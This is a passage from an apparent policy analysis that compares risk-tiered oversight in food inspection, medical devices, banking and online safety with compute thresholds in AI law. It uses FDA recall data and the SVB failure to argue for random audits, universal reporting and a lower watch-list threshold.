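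*When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) proposes a matrix for regulating low-risk sites, the Good Regulatory Intervention Design (GRID). Regulators classify a site by the nature of its risk and of the people who run it, then use the result to choose their methods and how intensively to apply them. *Risk governance and risk-based regulation* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2019) adds that firms differ in both their motivation and their capacity to comply. If regulators applied this approach to uncovered AI developers, a university group with no safety staff might need only guidance and a free test, whereas a well-funded company that had deliberately trained just below the compute threshold should be inspected.

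Some agencies also visit a few sites at random. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended combining targeted visits to high-risk areas, random visits to keep inspections unpredictable, and reactive visits after complaints or worrying audits (openparliament.ca). Blanc and Faure (2018), in *Smart Enforcement*, discuss the claim that inspectors should instead choose sites by risk, because random visits mostly find nothing.

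The strongest reason for random visits is that they test the ratings. Suppose that the violation rate among the 950 low-risk sites has risen from 3 to 12 per cent. An agency that never visits them won't notice. If it visits 50 at random, it has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least four violators, compared with 6 per cent at the old rate. Fifty visits are too few to fix most of the sector's violations, but they can show that the agency's assessment of the sector is out of date. AI regulators need this kind of warning more than food inspectors do, because newly published training methods can make AI systems more dangerous.

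### Medical devices and their recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk rather than size. Devices in the lowest class, such as tongue depressors, usually need no formal testing. Those in the middle class, such as powered wheelchairs, generally need 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Devices in the highest class, such as implantable pacemakers, need premarket approval, backed by a clinical trial.

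In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021), Dubin, Simon and colleagues followed every device that entered the market by either route between 2008 and 2017 and counted recalls until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| With any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| With a recall of the most serious kind | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
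| Chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a most serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

After adjusting for time on the market, devices in the upper tier had 2.7 times the lower tier's rate of recall and 7.3 times its rate of the most serious recalls. Yet 93 per cent of the devices with a most serious recall came from the lower tier, because nearly all devices are in that tier. The lower tier's large share of serious recalls is therefore not by itself evidence that the lighter route was failing, but regulators who left that tier alone because of its lower rates would miss most of the dangerous devices.

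Earlier studies had reached the opposite result. One, described in *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, found 11.5 times as many recalls per device for the lighter route. Dubin and colleagues think that some of these studies counted each approved modification of a high-risk device as a separate device, which made the stricter route look much safer. AI researchers could easily make the same mistake by counting every fine-tuned copy of a small model as a new model, which would make the rate of incidents per uncovered model look tiny.

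None of this shows whether lighter review makes a device less safe, because the two groups contain different products. A pacemaker is more dangerous than a wheelchair whichever review route it goes through. The FDA also watches high-risk devices more closely after approval, so it may find more of their faults. To measure the effect of the route, researchers would have to compare similar devices that went through different routes.

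Some high-risk devices have gone through the lighter route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, describes a study of 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009. Eighty involved devices cleared through 510(k), and 13 of those 80 belonged to the highest risk class, which is supposed to need premarket approval. The researchers suggested that a stricter review might have caught some of the faults sooner, but acknowledged that the trials might have been too small. So even a system that classifies each product by its risk puts some in the wrong tier.

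Recall rates also vary widely within the lower tier. In Dubin and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 16 per cent of radiology devices but under 3 per cent of those used in physical medicine. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 6.2 per cent for plastic surgery devices that took the lighter route. An average for everything below a threshold is therefore a poor guide to any one kind of product there.

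### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

These fields differ from AI regulation, and from one another, in how well their thresholds identify the entities that need more scrutiny and in what regulators can see and do about entities below the threshold.

| Field | Does the sorting measure track risk? | What regulators can see below the line | Duties below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Mostly, for damage to the financial system | Regular financial reports and examinations | Capital rules, examinations |
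| UK online services | For the number of people exposed, not for severity | Risk assessments on request, complaints | Illegal content and child safety |
| US medical devices | Fairly well, since it is based on risk | Clearance files, fault reports, recalls | Proof of equivalence for most |
| AI in the EU | For the first appearance of a dangerous capability | Documentation from most model providers | Documentation, copyright, rules on use |
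| AI under US state frontier laws | As in the EU | Very little | None |

Size is an imperfect guide to risk in banking too. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's 2023 review, wrote that SVB's failure had spread trouble in ways "not contemplated" by the Fed's system of tiers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. But a bank with $1 billion in assets cannot lose $100 billion of deposits in a day, so its size limits the damage its failure can do. A given amount of training compute does not limit damage in this way for long, because training methods keep improving.

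The state frontier laws fall furthest short of bank and online platform regulation in what regulators can see and what duties companies have. Even when SVB received the least supervision, it had about eight supervisors, who could demand its accounts and had already found some of its weaknesses. Small websites were already subject to the basic duties in Britain's online safety law, so Ofcom could pursue them by changing its priorities, without a new statute. If California's officials became equally worried about a small AI model, SB 53 would give them no duty to enforce against its developer and no report to read. The British experience therefore strengthens the case for requiring every developer to report, and suggests also requiring them to answer a regulator's questions.

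The main difference between AI and banking is how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The Fed is considering whether to update its asset thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. If inflation and growth together raise bank assets by 5 per cent a year, a fixed threshold becomes three times as strict as intended in about 22 years. The computation needed for a given AI capability may fall threefold in one year and, at that rate, by a factor of 243 in five. Also, while an outdated bank threshold covers banks that regulators never meant to include, an outdated compute threshold misses models as capable as those it once covered.

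Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) gives some idea of how a slow supervisory system copes with fast change. The bank tripled in size in about two years, and when its trouble began, supervisors were still applying a rating from when it was smaller. A threefold change in two years would be slow for AI.

Ofcom's watch list could help, though it would need adjusting. The list covers services, including Wikipedia, that have reached at least 75 per cent of the user threshold for Category 1. The same margin in the EU's AI law would put models above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP on a watch list. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, they would make up the missing quarter in about three months, which is hardly enough time to arrange a test. To give officials two years' notice, the list would have to start at a ninth of the threshold, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
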